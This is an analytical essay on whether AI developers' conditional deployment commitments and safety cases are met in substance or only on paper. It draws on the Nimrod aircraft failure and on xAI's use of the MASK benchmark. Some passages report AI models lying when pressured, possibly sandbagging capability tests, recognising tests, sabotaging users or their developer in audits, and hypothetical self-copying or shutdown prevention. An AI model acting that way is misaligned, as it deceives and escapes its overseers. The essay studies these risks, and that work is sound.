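# Conditional deployment commitments in AI safety frameworks: whether they are met in substance or on paper

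## What a conditional commitment promises and how it can be met

A conditional deployment commitment is a promise by an AI developer to release a model, or keep developing it, only if certain conditions hold. Developers make these promises in their safety frameworks, the policies they publish on how they assess and limit severe risks from their models. These risks include help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks and AI systems that escape human control. Companies define "severe" differently; Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) concerns events on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

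These commitments began as voluntary, and the company that makes one usually also decides whether it has kept it. A company meets its commitment in substance if it gathers and judges evidence in a way that allows the findings to stop or change the deployment. It meets the commitment on paper if it takes and records every required step but no plausible finding would have changed what it did. The two can look the same from outside, because both can end in a release and a file of documents.

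### The parts of the promise

Most of these promises are if-then commitments. The developer promises that if a model reaches a stated capability, it will put stated safeguards in place before continuing. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, explained it in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute, using an example about weapons of mass destruction. His example has five parts that recur in some form in most real commitments.

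A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability that triggers the promise. For example, Karnofsky imagines a malicious person with a college education, no relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. A model crosses the threshold if its coaching can give this person a substantial chance (he suggests more than 10%) of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

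The ideal test would give one group of novices the model and a control group only search engines and textbooks, then compare how many in each group succeed in making a biological weapon. Nobody can run that experiment. Researchers can approximate it with harmless stand-ins for the pathogen, but this is slow and expensive, so developers mostly use much easier tests, such as question sets in biology and chemistry. A low score is good evidence that a model is safe in this respect, because a model that cannot answer the questions would probably be a poor coach. A high score is much weaker evidence of danger, since the model might still fail to get a novice through months of laboratory work, and someone then has to judge whether it could.

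A model with a dangerous ability can still score low if the testers prompt it badly, and Karnofsky doubts that anyone will ever fully rule out such an ability. Developers allow for this with a buffer, setting their tests to trigger before a model reaches the real threshold. Anthropic promised in 2023 to test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, the computing power that training would have taken without improvements in technique). It aimed for the tests to trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would reach the threshold.

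The safeguards in the "then" part are output filters, monitoring, restricted access and protection of the model's weights. The weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who steals them can remove its training to refuse dangerous requests. In Karnofsky's example, the safeguards must reliably stop a determined user from getting the advice and make it highly unlikely that a terrorist group could get the weights.

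The last two parts of a conditional commitment are a judge and a consequence. The judge decides whether the model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough, and the consequence applies if they are not. In Karnofsky's version, the developer may not deploy or even store the model until it can put the safeguards in place. In 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release whenever its models became too capable for its safety measures.

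### Where the idea came from and how far it has spread

The proposal goes back to *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) by METR, a nonprofit, then called ARC Evals, that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR asked each developer to state which abilities it could handle with its present protections, and at what point it would stop until the protections improved. Part of the appeal was political, because people who expect dangerous abilities soon and people who think they will never arrive can make the same conditional promise. If the sceptics turn out to be right, they would have to do little more than some testing. METR added the proviso that the tests have to be accurate enough. It expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not offer the policies as a substitute for regulation.

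Anthropic's policy took effect the same month, September 2023, and OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework that December. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, published between the two for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, listed "responsible capability scaling" first among nine practices. This practice included risk thresholds that companies would specify in advance. Google DeepMind had a framework by mid-2024. Its first version listed thresholds and safeguards but did not specify which safeguards applied at each threshold, so the company would decide case by case.

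The largest single expansion came on 21 May 2024, when sixteen companies from the United States, China, the United Arab Emirates and elsewhere agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks of this kind, as announced in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). The promise that drew attention was to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep its risks below the thresholds. The full text, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is worded more carefully. Companies will proceed "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds", so the companies themselves judge whether the condition is met. Each company also sets its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and may revise its approach if it publishes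 its reasons.

By 2026 the practice was common among leading developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the science written with guidance from over 100 experts, counts twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Many of the actions in these frameworks depend on if-then commitments, and developers have acted on some of them. In 2025 several developers announced that they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold, and applied stronger safeguards as a precaution.

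Conditions for halting are less common in safety policies than deployment safeguards or accountability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, updated December 2025) compares the policies of twelve companies. All twelve describe deployment safeguards and some form of accountability. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development. Only six companies appear in METR's lists for all three of these last elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. This count predates Anthropic's decision in 2026 to drop its promise to pause.

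The frameworks also attach different kinds of consequences to risk levels, as a comparison by Bengio and colleagues shows. Meta's framework rules out releasing a model at the "high" risk level. NVIDIA's requires a detailed risk assessment and a business unit leader's approval for a model with the second-highest of five risk scores. NVIDIA can fully meet this requirement without changing the model or its release date.

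### Safety cases

The weakness of a list of required safeguards is that someone has to know in advance which safeguards will be enough. Some developers have therefore turned to the safety case, a tool from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. In a safety case, a developer sets out step by step why the evidence shows that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting.

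*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a safety case for a model that anyone can use online. Its main claim is that the chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below one in ten million per year. The argument is that the model is incapable of causing such an event because it lacks a series of dangerous abilities it would need. The evidence consists of test results, reports by outside red-teamers (people whose job is to attack the system) and expert advice on where to set the thresholds. The case's stated scope allows for about a year of improvement in how people prompt the model and connect it to other software. Once progress uses up that allowance, the developer has to write a new case.

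A developer who has to meet a fixed list of requirements can do everything on it and still produce a dangerous product if the list was poorly chosen, and has no duty to notice. A safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to explain why the evidence is enough to overturn that assumption. Buhl and colleagues conclude that a safety case must show that the company followed its safety framework and also justify the framework itself, including why a model just under the threshold is safe to release.

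A safety case depends more on its reviewer than a list of rules does. Anyone can check a public list of rules easily and get the same result each time, but a safety case may be long, technical and partly secret, and a bad one can pass because reviewing it takes judgement. Critics have long argued that safety cases give false assurance, and the standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft whose safety case turned into paperwork. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do. A company that promises a safety case can comply on paper but not in substance as easily as one that promises to run a test, and perhaps more easily, because a persuasive writer can make weak evidence look convincing.

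### Five questions

Anthropic recognized this problem from the start, describing compliance at the higher safety levels in its 2023 policy as "not just a procedural matter". Red-teaming a model over its next threshold met the commitment only if world-class experts spent, by Anthropic's estimate, at least many dozens of hours per topic and failed to get seriously dangerous help from the model. The policy lists its procedural commitments (reports, approvals, a responsible officer) under a separate heading, as ways to make sure the substantive ones are met.

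To tell whether it did happen in a particular case, it helps to ask five things.

1. Who decides whether the condition applies? Before anyone looks at safeguards, someone has to say that the model has crossed the threshold, or that the rule covers this kind of release at all. If that person says no, the rest of the promise never comes into play.
2. What finding would make the answer no? This could be a score, a successful attack by a red team, or a gap in an argument. If nobody can describe such a finding beforehand, it is hard to see how the evidence could matter.
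3. Who judges the evidence? It may be the team that built the model, a separate internal group, the board or an outside assessor. In the process that Buhl and colleagues recommend, one group writes the safety case, another reviews it, and the leadership then decides.
4. What happens if the answer is no? The release may stop, or go ahead in a restricted form, or the company may simply hold another meeting.
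5. Can the rule be changed before it binds?

A sensible policy has to allow for revision, because the science is young and some tests will turn out to be wrong. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, if a test triggered and further analysis showed that the test had been too cautious, the company could design new tests, amend the policy with its board's approval, and resume training. That is a reasonable way to treat a false alarm, but a company could also use it to change a rule just when the rule starts to constrain it, and outsiders may find it difficult to tell which has happened. METR originally proposed that changes should not happen "in a rushed or opaque way", which would slow the second kind of change without forbidding it.

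Escape clauses raise the same difficulty. METR would let a developer continue if rivals were scaling dangerously and it had exhausted every other way to stop them, provided it told its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic's 2023 clause was narrower and applied to an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state heading for imminent catastrophe. Karnofsky's short sample wording is much looser. A company might stop adhering once a rival that makes no such promise is close to building a more capable model, a condition that could often be met in a competitive industry.

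### Two companies with the same forms

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, have adopted the same rule. If a model can meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, the company will release it only once safeguards reliably prevent that help. Each company has a new model that crosses this threshold. Both complete the same three forms: a capability report, a red-team report and a statement that the safeguards are sufficient. Each company's head of safety and chief executive sign them.

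Six weeks before the planned launch, Alder gives outside virologists the version it plans to release. Before testing starts, the head of safety writes down that if the virologists get usable answers to more than two of forty dangerous laboratory questions, Alder will delay the launch until its engineers have fixed the problem and a new round of testing produces two or fewer usable answers. She has the authority to hold the launch herself. The virologists get a usable answer to one question.

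Birch has already announced its launch date. Four days before launch, some of its own staff attack an earlier version of the model with the same forty questions. Nobody has decided how many usable answers would be too many. They also get one usable answer, and the report concludes that the remaining weaknesses are limited and that the company will monitor them.

Both companies release their models. If the testers at each company instead got nine usable answers, Alder would delay its launch. Birch never said what nine would mean, its customers are waiting, and because its staff tested an old version, someone could plausibly suggest that the newer one is better. The sentence about limited weaknesses would still seem to fit. The same two people would sign the same form, and nobody at Birch would have lied or broken the rule as written.

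Alder's method also has drawbacks. Two out of forty is a somewhat arbitrary limit, and METR worried in 2023 about tests that constantly raise false alarms. Buhl and colleagues think very specific promises may be a mistake for future systems that nobody yet understands well. Setting a number also doesn't guarantee a meaningful commitment. If Alder had set its limit at thirty, no plausible result would have reached it, and its commitment would have been as much on paper as Birch's. A reviewer who uses judgement and is really free to refuse could do the job without a number. But then whether the commitment is met in substance depends mostly on the third question, which outsiders can do little to answer at present. Bengio and colleagues find no established way to validate a developer's decision to accept a risk before release, and no standardised external audits of whether developers follow their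 frameworks.

### What procedure is good for

The forms have some value, partly because deadlines move work forward. Anthropic promised in 2023 to define its next danger level, and the tests for it, before it first trained a model at the level below. Karnofsky quotes the company as saying that its security, red-teaming and other teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of having the safeguards ready in time. That is the company's own account, but it is plausible that a deadline would have this effect, which makes binding commitments harder to identify. If a promise makes a company build its safeguards two years early, the company will later find it easy to approve the release. A record with no refusals is therefore what one would expect both from a company that ignores its own tests and from one that prepared well.

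Naming an officer makes one person responsible for noticing when a company falls short of its commitments. Anthropic's 2023 policy required its Responsible Scaling Officer to report every quarter to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, another of the company's governing bodies, and to list any deficiencies. An officer can still write a bland report, but reporting a deficiency in writing makes it harder for the board to claim later that it did not know.

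Written reasons probably help most in meeting a commitment in substance. Buhl and colleagues point out that setting out an argument step by step exposes gaps that stay hidden when everyone merely agrees that the model seems fine. It also lets a critic dispute one step instead of the whole conclusion, and if a safeguard later fails, readers can trace which claims depended on it. Outsiders badly need this material. Bengio and colleagues cite scarce public information as one reason so few external assessments exist.

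Even Birch benefited from its paperwork. Its staff found one real weakness that the engineers could fix. The red-team report also records the test date and model version, so an auditor reading it a year later can ask why the company tested the wrong version. Without the rule, there would probably have been no test or report.

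## The Nimrod aircraft: a safety case that became paperwork

The Royal Air Force (RAF) flew the Nimrod, a maritime reconnaissance aircraft, for about four decades. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 refuelled in the air on its way to a mission over Afghanistan. Eleven minutes later the crew reported a fire warning, and within a minute the fire had breached the pressure hull. The crew turned towards Kandahar and declared an emergency. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* puts the last radio contact five minutes after the first warning. Shortly afterwards the pilot of another aircraft reported that the Nimrod had exploded. All 14 people on board died.

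The British government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation barrister, to find out why Nimrod XV230 was lost, and he published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints the executive summary. In his view, fuel most likely overflowed during refuelling, collected in a compartment beside a fuel tank and caught fire on a duct that carried hot air. Engineers had created this danger in three stages. They fitted one part of the duct in about 1969, another in about 1979 and permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. In a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that the pipes were at 400 degrees and that the compartment had no fire suppression system.

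BAE Systems, the manufacturer, responded that the cause "will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Most of the wreckage disappeared after the crash. But Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the fuel caught fire at the duct, so his judgement of the safety case does not depend on where the fuel came from.

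### Four years of work

New regulations in September 2002 required safety cases for military aircraft. Work on the Nimrod's safety case had begun in April 2001. It lasted until March 2005 and cost over £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

BAE Systems, whose predecessors had designed and modified the aircraft, carried out the first two of the safety case's three phases. Its engineers had to identify the hazards, assess how serious each was and find ways to control it. By the handover in 2004, they had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". These groups overlap, since H73, the fire hazard at the duct, was in both. For many of the open hazards, the engineers had only vaguely recommended further work.

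BAE Systems handed over the work at meetings with the Nimrod project team at the Ministry of Defence (MOD) and with QinetiQ, a defence technology company serving as independent adviser. It gave both the impression that it had completed the task properly. According to the review's summary, BAE Systems deliberately did not disclose how many hazards were still open.

QinetiQ was supposed to catch this kind of problem, but it never clarified its role. It sent an inadequately briefed representative to the critical meeting and asked no intelligent questions. It then signed off the work without reading any of the BAE Systems reports. Haddon-Cave told the nuclear engineers that the sign-off took place in a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

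The project team signed too. It had put a relatively junior person in charge of the safety case and had not read the reports carefully. In the third phase, the team had to decide what to do about the remaining hazards, and it rated H73 as "Tolerable". In November 2004, about four months before the work ended, part of the same kind of duct burst on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call", but the safety case still missed the danger. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft at RAF Kinloss might have helped, but they had no part in writing the safety case, and very few of them knew it existed.

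### The belief that the aircraft was safe anyway

Haddon-Cave blamed much of this on a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Someone who believes this will tend to treat an open hazard as a form to finish later. The work became what Haddon-Cave called a "paperwork and 'tickbox' exercise".

The Nimrod's thirty years of flying were weaker evidence of safety than they looked, because much of that good record came from a younger aircraft in lighter use. The fleet was ageing, and the RAF had used it much more heavily since the late 1990s, over Kosovo, Iraq and Afghanistan. The permanent refuelling equipment dated only from about 1989. Fuel had also leaked in the 1970s and 1980s without causing a disaster, and people had come to treat leaks as normal.

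MOD staff were also dealing with cost cuts and reorganisation. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the review, reports that a team inspecting the Nimrod fleet in 1998 warned of overstretched staff and a growing conflict between shrinking resources and rising demands. Officials dismissed the warning as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The organisation that supported the aircraft then had to cut its costs by 20% in about five years. The leader of the Nimrod project team said he felt "abandoned" when the MOD removed a tier of supervision above him.

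The five questions help to locate the failure, which lay with the people who judged the evidence. The regulations covered military aircraft in general, so nobody could avoid the requirement by deciding that it did not apply. The engineers had also left a catastrophic fire hazard open, which should have led to a refusal. But BAE Systems was assessing a design it had inherited from its own predecessors, and each of the three organisations could assume that another had done the checking.

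A refusal would have forced the MOD to modify or ground a fleet that was already in service and that commanders needed for two wars, while its replacement was late. The project team could avoid this without changing the rule, by giving the hazard a milder rating. The same can happen wherever the people who need an approval also assign the level of risk.

### What Haddon-Cave proposed

Haddon-Cave wanted the MOD to keep using safety cases, and in his 2017 speech he still called them "invaluable" if used properly. He objected to "paper safety", in which an organisation produces documents that declare a system safe but neglects the work that would make it safe. Consultants wrote long safety cases partly to justify their invoices, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors checked the process and ignored the substance. A few years earlier, a former railway inspector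 had made a similar complaint to the public inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, testifying that auditors chased paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

He proposed to rename the documents "risk cases", to make clear that they were for managing risk and that nobody should assume safety. The MOD would write them itself, with a major part played by the crews and mechanics who worked with the aircraft. Each type of aircraft would have one concise risk case and one register of its risks, which staff would maintain for as long as it flew. The risk case would give "reasonable confirmation" that operators were keeping the risks as low as reasonably practicable, rather than prove that the aircraft was safe. Under this British standard, operators can stop reducing a risk once any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

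He also wanted a regulator independent of the people who bought and ran the aircraft. The MOD accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations (Haddon-Cave, 2009, *Nimrod Review: Statement by Mr Charles Haddon-Cave QC*), and the Military Aviation Authority was established in April 2010. The new name for the documents did not last. *MASSC Issue 3*, a later manual for British military aircraft, still calls them safety cases, although it has a section on maintaining them throughout an aircraft's life.

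Independent regulation probably addresses the Nimrod failure more directly than the changes to the document do. A shorter, clearer safety case only helps people who intend to read it, so it would not have stopped QinetiQ from signing without reading any of the reports.

### Why people asked to show safety overlook danger

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek evidence for a conclusion one already holds and overlook evidence against it. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies accidents, has argued in a series of papers that safety cases encourage it. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) summarises her criticism that the bias grows when engineers write the safety case after finishing the system, because they are then under pressure to show that it is safe. In her view, it also grows when their real goal is to produce a document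 that a regulation requires.

The usual method of writing a safety case leads the writer to look for supporting evidence at every step. The writer begins with a claim such as "this aircraft is acceptably safe", breaks it into smaller claims about each hazard, and looks for evidence for each one. If a duct bursts on another aircraft, the news has no obvious place in the document unless someone thinks to look for a problem. Many safety cases use Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram with the main claim at the top, and Haddon-Cave warned that these diagrams can become self-fulfilling prophecies. The reviewer can also pick up this bias, because they receive a finished argument for safety and judge it on its own terms.

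Leveson prefers regulators to prescribe a process. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Leveson (2014) argued that a company following a required process cannot choose which information the regulator sees. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld, was unconvinced, and asked in the same discussion why, if confirmation bias is such a big problem, the engineers who certify civil aircraft don't suffer from it just as badly. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, another message to the list, adds that some companies present the same arguments for the same equipment under both systems, and that assessors do not seem to treat them differently.

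These objections come from professional experience, not a controlled comparison, but they weaken the claim that safety cases are especially prone to bias. A prescribed process has its own weakness, since people can complete the steps without thinking about them, which is more or less what happened with the Nimrod. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, is more pessimistic and holds that research has shown it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce an untainted safety case.

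Leveson's theory that bias makes people weigh evidence badly also fits the Nimrod case less well than it seems to. QinetiQ did not weigh the evidence at all, and BAE Systems deliberately hid the number of open hazards from its customer. The theory best explains why so few people thought the reports worth reading, since they believed they already knew the answer. Budget cuts, poor supervision and concealment explain much of the rest, and correcting people's reasoning habits would not necessarily remove these problems.

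### Looking for what would prove a claim wrong

Engineers who work with safety cases have accepted part of this criticism. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject the idea that engineers only write safety cases at the end of development, but they consider confirmation bias a credible worry. They also point out that the question of whether a method works and is worth its cost applies to any safety activity. Nobody has answered it for most of them, so the lack of proof does not count against safety cases in particular.

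Hawkins thinks the profession needs a better process more than it needs new diagrams or software. In his method, the engineer writes one layer of the argument as a proposal, then looks for challenges to it before writing the next layer. One kind of challenge, a rebuttal, is evidence that a claim is false. On the Nimrod, the burst duct of November 2004 would rebut a claim that the duct could not fail. Another kind, which Hawkins calls undercutting, shows that the evidence does not support the claim, though the claim may still be true. The age of the Nimrod fleet would undercut a claim that rested on 30 years of safe flights.

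The engineers must answer each challenge in the safety case. An independent reviewer then examines the whole argument, possibly several times during development, and the engineers update it when the system or its use changes. Hawkins also separates arguments about the hazards from arguments for trusting the evidence, such as the competence of the staff. Many safety cases mix the two, so a reader has to search through pages about staff and procedures to find out whether anyone has controlled the fire risk.

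He illustrates the method with a simplified insulin pump with three hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. The example makes the steps clear, but it is not evidence that the method prevents accidents. An author can also write weak challenges and answer them easily. Haddon-Cave cites a warning from Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at York, that a safety case needs one person who can write it well and another who can attack it well, and that organisations too often lack the second.

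BAE Systems had already marked hazard H73 as open, so recording objections would not have been enough for the Nimrod. Someone also had to be responsible for reading that entry and have the authority to refuse approval until an engineer had dealt with the hazard.

### How far the lesson carries to AI

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, argue that AI researchers have adopted the name and basic idea of the safety case but much less of its method. All three work at the University of York, as Hawkins does, and are to some extent defending their own discipline.

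Their main objection is that AI safety cases start too late. In aviation, a safety case is supposed to cover a system's whole life, from the first design decisions to retirement. Engineers test a jet engine by firing birds into it, but that test is only part of the argument, because the engine is safe mainly as a result of choices they made while designing it. The AI safety cases that researchers have sketched so far mostly begin with a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because testers could not find a dangerous ability or could not get past the safeguards.

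A whole-life safety case for an AI model would start much earlier. For example, the developer might leave information about weapons out of the training data, or consider before building a new type of model whether its reasoning would be harder for people to follow. After release, staff would keep checking the safety case against what they learned until the company withdrew the model. In 2026, OpenAI moved towards an earlier start by turning to safety cases for training.

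A developer who writes the safety case only at release has already paid for the model and has few options left, such as adding safeguards, restricting access or holding the model back. The developer is then strongly tempted to justify what already exists, and Feakins and colleagues think this is how the field could slip into paper safety without meaning to. They grant that AI researchers do not set out to write documents that merely confirm safety, and that many of their tests are rigorous.

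They also argue that AI researchers recommend safety cases because other industries have used them for decades. If the researchers leave out the methods those industries rely on, that record no longer supports the recommendation. The reasoning is sound, although the record was weak evidence to begin with.

The Nimrod example supports their argument only in part. The aircraft's safety case was written some three decades after the RAF received the first Nimrod, but Haddon-Cave concluded that a skilled and careful team would still have found the fire risk and prevented the crash. Writing a safety case late makes paper safety more likely, but a late one can still work if the people who write it are really looking for hazards and someone can act on what they find.

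A safety case for an AI model also has to rely more on tests of the finished product than one for an engine does, because developers often cannot predict which abilities a model will gain from training. An engine designer can usually calculate how a change to a part will affect the risk of failure. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that many of the quantitative methods of safety engineering may not work well on AI systems. A whole-life case would still record why the developer made each choice, but it might give less assurance than it would for an engine.

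Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects to safety cases more fundamentally. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they make people think less clearly about the evidence, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. They think Greenblatt has identified what is wrong with current AI safety cases and has raised an issue that safety engineers have long debated.

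The reply is partly right, because a developer who gathers evidence from the beginning will have some of it before anyone is committed to releasing the model. But a whole-life safety case still has to conclude that the system is acceptably safe, and its authors know this from the start. A plain report of the evidence could conclude "we don't know". Greenblatt's worry therefore still applies unless the authors are also free to reach that conclusion and someone else decides what to do about it.

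An early and influential paper on AI safety cases recommended that reviewers also consider a "risk case", which argues that the danger is too great. This would address the bias more directly. Feakins and colleagues object that the MOD examined risk cases and rejected them, and that they were meant to replace safety cases rather than accompany them. But Haddon-Cave's risk case was a single document under a new name, whereas the AI proposal adds a second document, written by people whose job is to argue against release. The MOD's decision is therefore little evidence of whether the AI proposal would work.

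The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that promotes safety cases for AI, acknowledges that "we can't yet write full and correct safety cases" for the most advanced models (Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, an undated post that seems to predate February 2025). Researchers do not know how to word the main claim, how to measure their confidence in an argument or how far a test result applies outside the test. Future models might also deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities.

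The institute's researchers suggest that a developer could start the safety case during development and keep updating it, rather than write it only at release. Engineers could then consult it when deciding, for instance, whether to train a model to refuse a certain kind of request. This answers some of the complaints from York, but it does not supply the missing science.

The comparison with the Nimrod understates how hard it is to review an AI safety case. A competent engineer can recognise the danger of fuel near a 400-degree pipe, and the MOD could have avoided the accident by reading its own documents with care. But an honest and diligent reviewer may read an entire AI safety case and still not know whether its argument is sound.

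By the institute's account, when the post appeared nobody could produce a complete safety case showing that a model's risk was acceptable. A promise to release a model only with such a case would therefore, if taken strictly, have blocked every release it covered. A company that has made this promise is more likely to accept an incomplete safety case, and then someone has to decide which gaps are tolerable, as the Nimrod project team had the power to do for H73.

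## xAI: a benchmark score as the condition for release

In 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok models, tied release to a test score. A developer that does this can avoid judging an incomplete safety argument.

xAI (2025) had published a draft framework that February. It covered only models that the company had not yet begun to develop, and xAI promised an update within three months. The update took six. In July xAI released Grok 4, its most capable model at the time, and Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, noted the missing documents.

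On 20 August xAI (2025) published the finished *Risk Management Framework*. It sets a numerical condition for each of two risks, malicious use and loss of control. For malicious use, xAI would deploy a system only if it answered fewer than 5% of restricted questions about biology and chemistry, on a private test built with the biosecurity group SecureBio. For loss of control, the system's dishonesty rate on the public benchmark MASK had to be below 50%. xAI called these its "risk acceptance criteria for system deployment" and said it planned to add more.

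### What MASK measures

MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) is a set of 1,000 questions that test whether a model will state something it believes to be false when it has a reason to. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the tester first records the model's answer in a situation where lying is advantageous. The tester then asks about the same matter in an independent setting, to find out what the model believes, and compares the two answers.

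For example, the tester might tell the model to act as press officer for a company whose product has injured customers, and then have a journalist ask whether anyone has been hurt. The model lies if it denies the injuries to the journalist but consistently reports them when asked in other contexts. The dishonesty rate is the number of questions on which the model explicitly contradicts a belief it consistently holds, divided by the total number of questions.

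This definition separates lying from ignorance, because a model that repeats a false belief isn't counted as lying. A model that dodges the question, or whose beliefs change each time someone asks, isn't counted as lying either. So a dishonesty rate of 43% doesn't mean that the model told the truth the other 57% of the time.

### The scores

Grok 4 scored 43%, and xAI published that figure on the same day as the 50% limit.

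Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a rate of 71.9% for a programming model, which xAI released anyway. The company compared the figure with Grok 4's but did not mention the limit. It suggested that its safety training might be partly responsible, since this taught the model to answer any query that did not show a clear intent to do something prohibited. xAI had run the test because people could use the model as a general assistant, but it saw no serious concern because it did not expect many people to do so.

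A critic on the forum LessWrong spotted the breach from the published score. The critic's post, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, pointed out that xAI had written the limit without any exception for a model's abilities or intended use. xAI might have cited a clause in the framework allowing that the expected benefits of some types of release could outweigh the risks a benchmark had identified, but it did not.

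In September, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reported 47% when the model reasoned before answering and 63%, which was over the limit, when it replied directly. xAI also found that adding one line to the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, cut the rates to 21% and 54%. The line told the model to answer truthfully and not mislead the user. xAI left it out of the prompt it deployed and recommended that developers who cared about truthfulness add such instructions themselves. A month earlier, xAI had written in its framework that it used the system prompt to instruct its models not to deceive users.

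The next model scored just under the 50% limit, at 49% with reasoning and 46% without, according to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025). Treating the 1,000 questions as a random sample gives a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points for a rate near one half, so 49% is not clearly different from 50%.

xAI (2025) revised the framework in December to comply with a new California law and kept both limits. The following April, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reported a much lower rate of 27%, on what it called a modified version of MASK. Grok 4.20 can work as one agent or as several together, and xAI gave no MASK result for the second mode because the test's prompts interfere with the instructions that the separate agents need. Nobody outside the company can tell whether that mode met the condition.

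It is even harder to tell whether xAI met its biology and chemistry limit. The LessWrong critic noted in 2025 that xAI had not said whether it did. The closest figures xAI published are for Grok 4.1's input filter, which screens users' questions. The filter missed 3% of restricted biology questions and none of the chemistry ones. When the tester added text meant to trick it, it missed 20% and 12%, respectively. xAI did not say whether the limit referred to either set of figures, and it may refer to neither, because the model can still refuse a question that gets past the filter.

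One in twenty is also less strict than it sounds if a user can rephrase and try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, fourteen attempts would give a user a better-than-even chance of getting an answer. At 20%, four attempts would be enough. Real attempts are not independent, so this is only a rough guide. Still, this test measures how well a safeguard works against the misuse it is meant to prevent, so it is more informative about danger than MASK.

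### What a pass shows about loss of control

xAI's reason for using MASK was that a tendency to deceive may make it more likely that people lose control of an AI system. That is plausible. People who supervise a model rely partly on what it tells them, and they have less to go on if it readily contradicts its own beliefs.

But MASK tests whether a model will lie when the situation pushes it to. xAI's own examples of loss of control are a system secretly copying itself across servers or preventing its own shutdown. A model that did this would be deceiving people on its own initiative, and it could still score well on MASK. A harmless, obedient model could score badly because it plays whatever part the prompt gives it. The newsletter version of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* says that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment", meaning AI systems that pursue disastrous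 goals of their own. This is a little too strong, given how much supervisors depend on honest answers, but a pass is very weak evidence that a model is controllable.

xAI later conceded part of the point. For Grok 4.5, xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* reported a dishonesty rate of only 0.67%, on a regraded test called MASK-Rectified that no longer counts obvious role-play as lying. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) gave 1.9% on the same test. Some of the earlier "lying" was probably role-play, then, although the models changed along with the grading and xAI did not publish old and new grades for the same model.

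xAI's framework warned that a model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. In a separate audit of Grok 4.20, the model said in 9% of cases that it might be in a test, and xAI acknowledged that it could have noticed more often without saying so. Grok 4.20 acted against its user's interests in 14% of the audit's sabotage scenarios and against xAI's in 4%, down from 23% and 12% for Grok 4. xAI designed these scenarios to provoke the behaviour, for instance by showing the model evidence that its operator was deliberately flooding a village, so the rates don't predict ordinary use. But they are more relevant to loss of control than MASK scores are, and xAI never set a limit for them.

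### How a question about risk became a checklist item

There is no agreed test for whether people could lose control of a model. xAI needed something it could measure before a release, and MASK was available. Once the company had written the MASK score into its framework, staff could settle the loss-of-control question by running the benchmark. The rule did not require them to check whether the score still had much to do with that risk.

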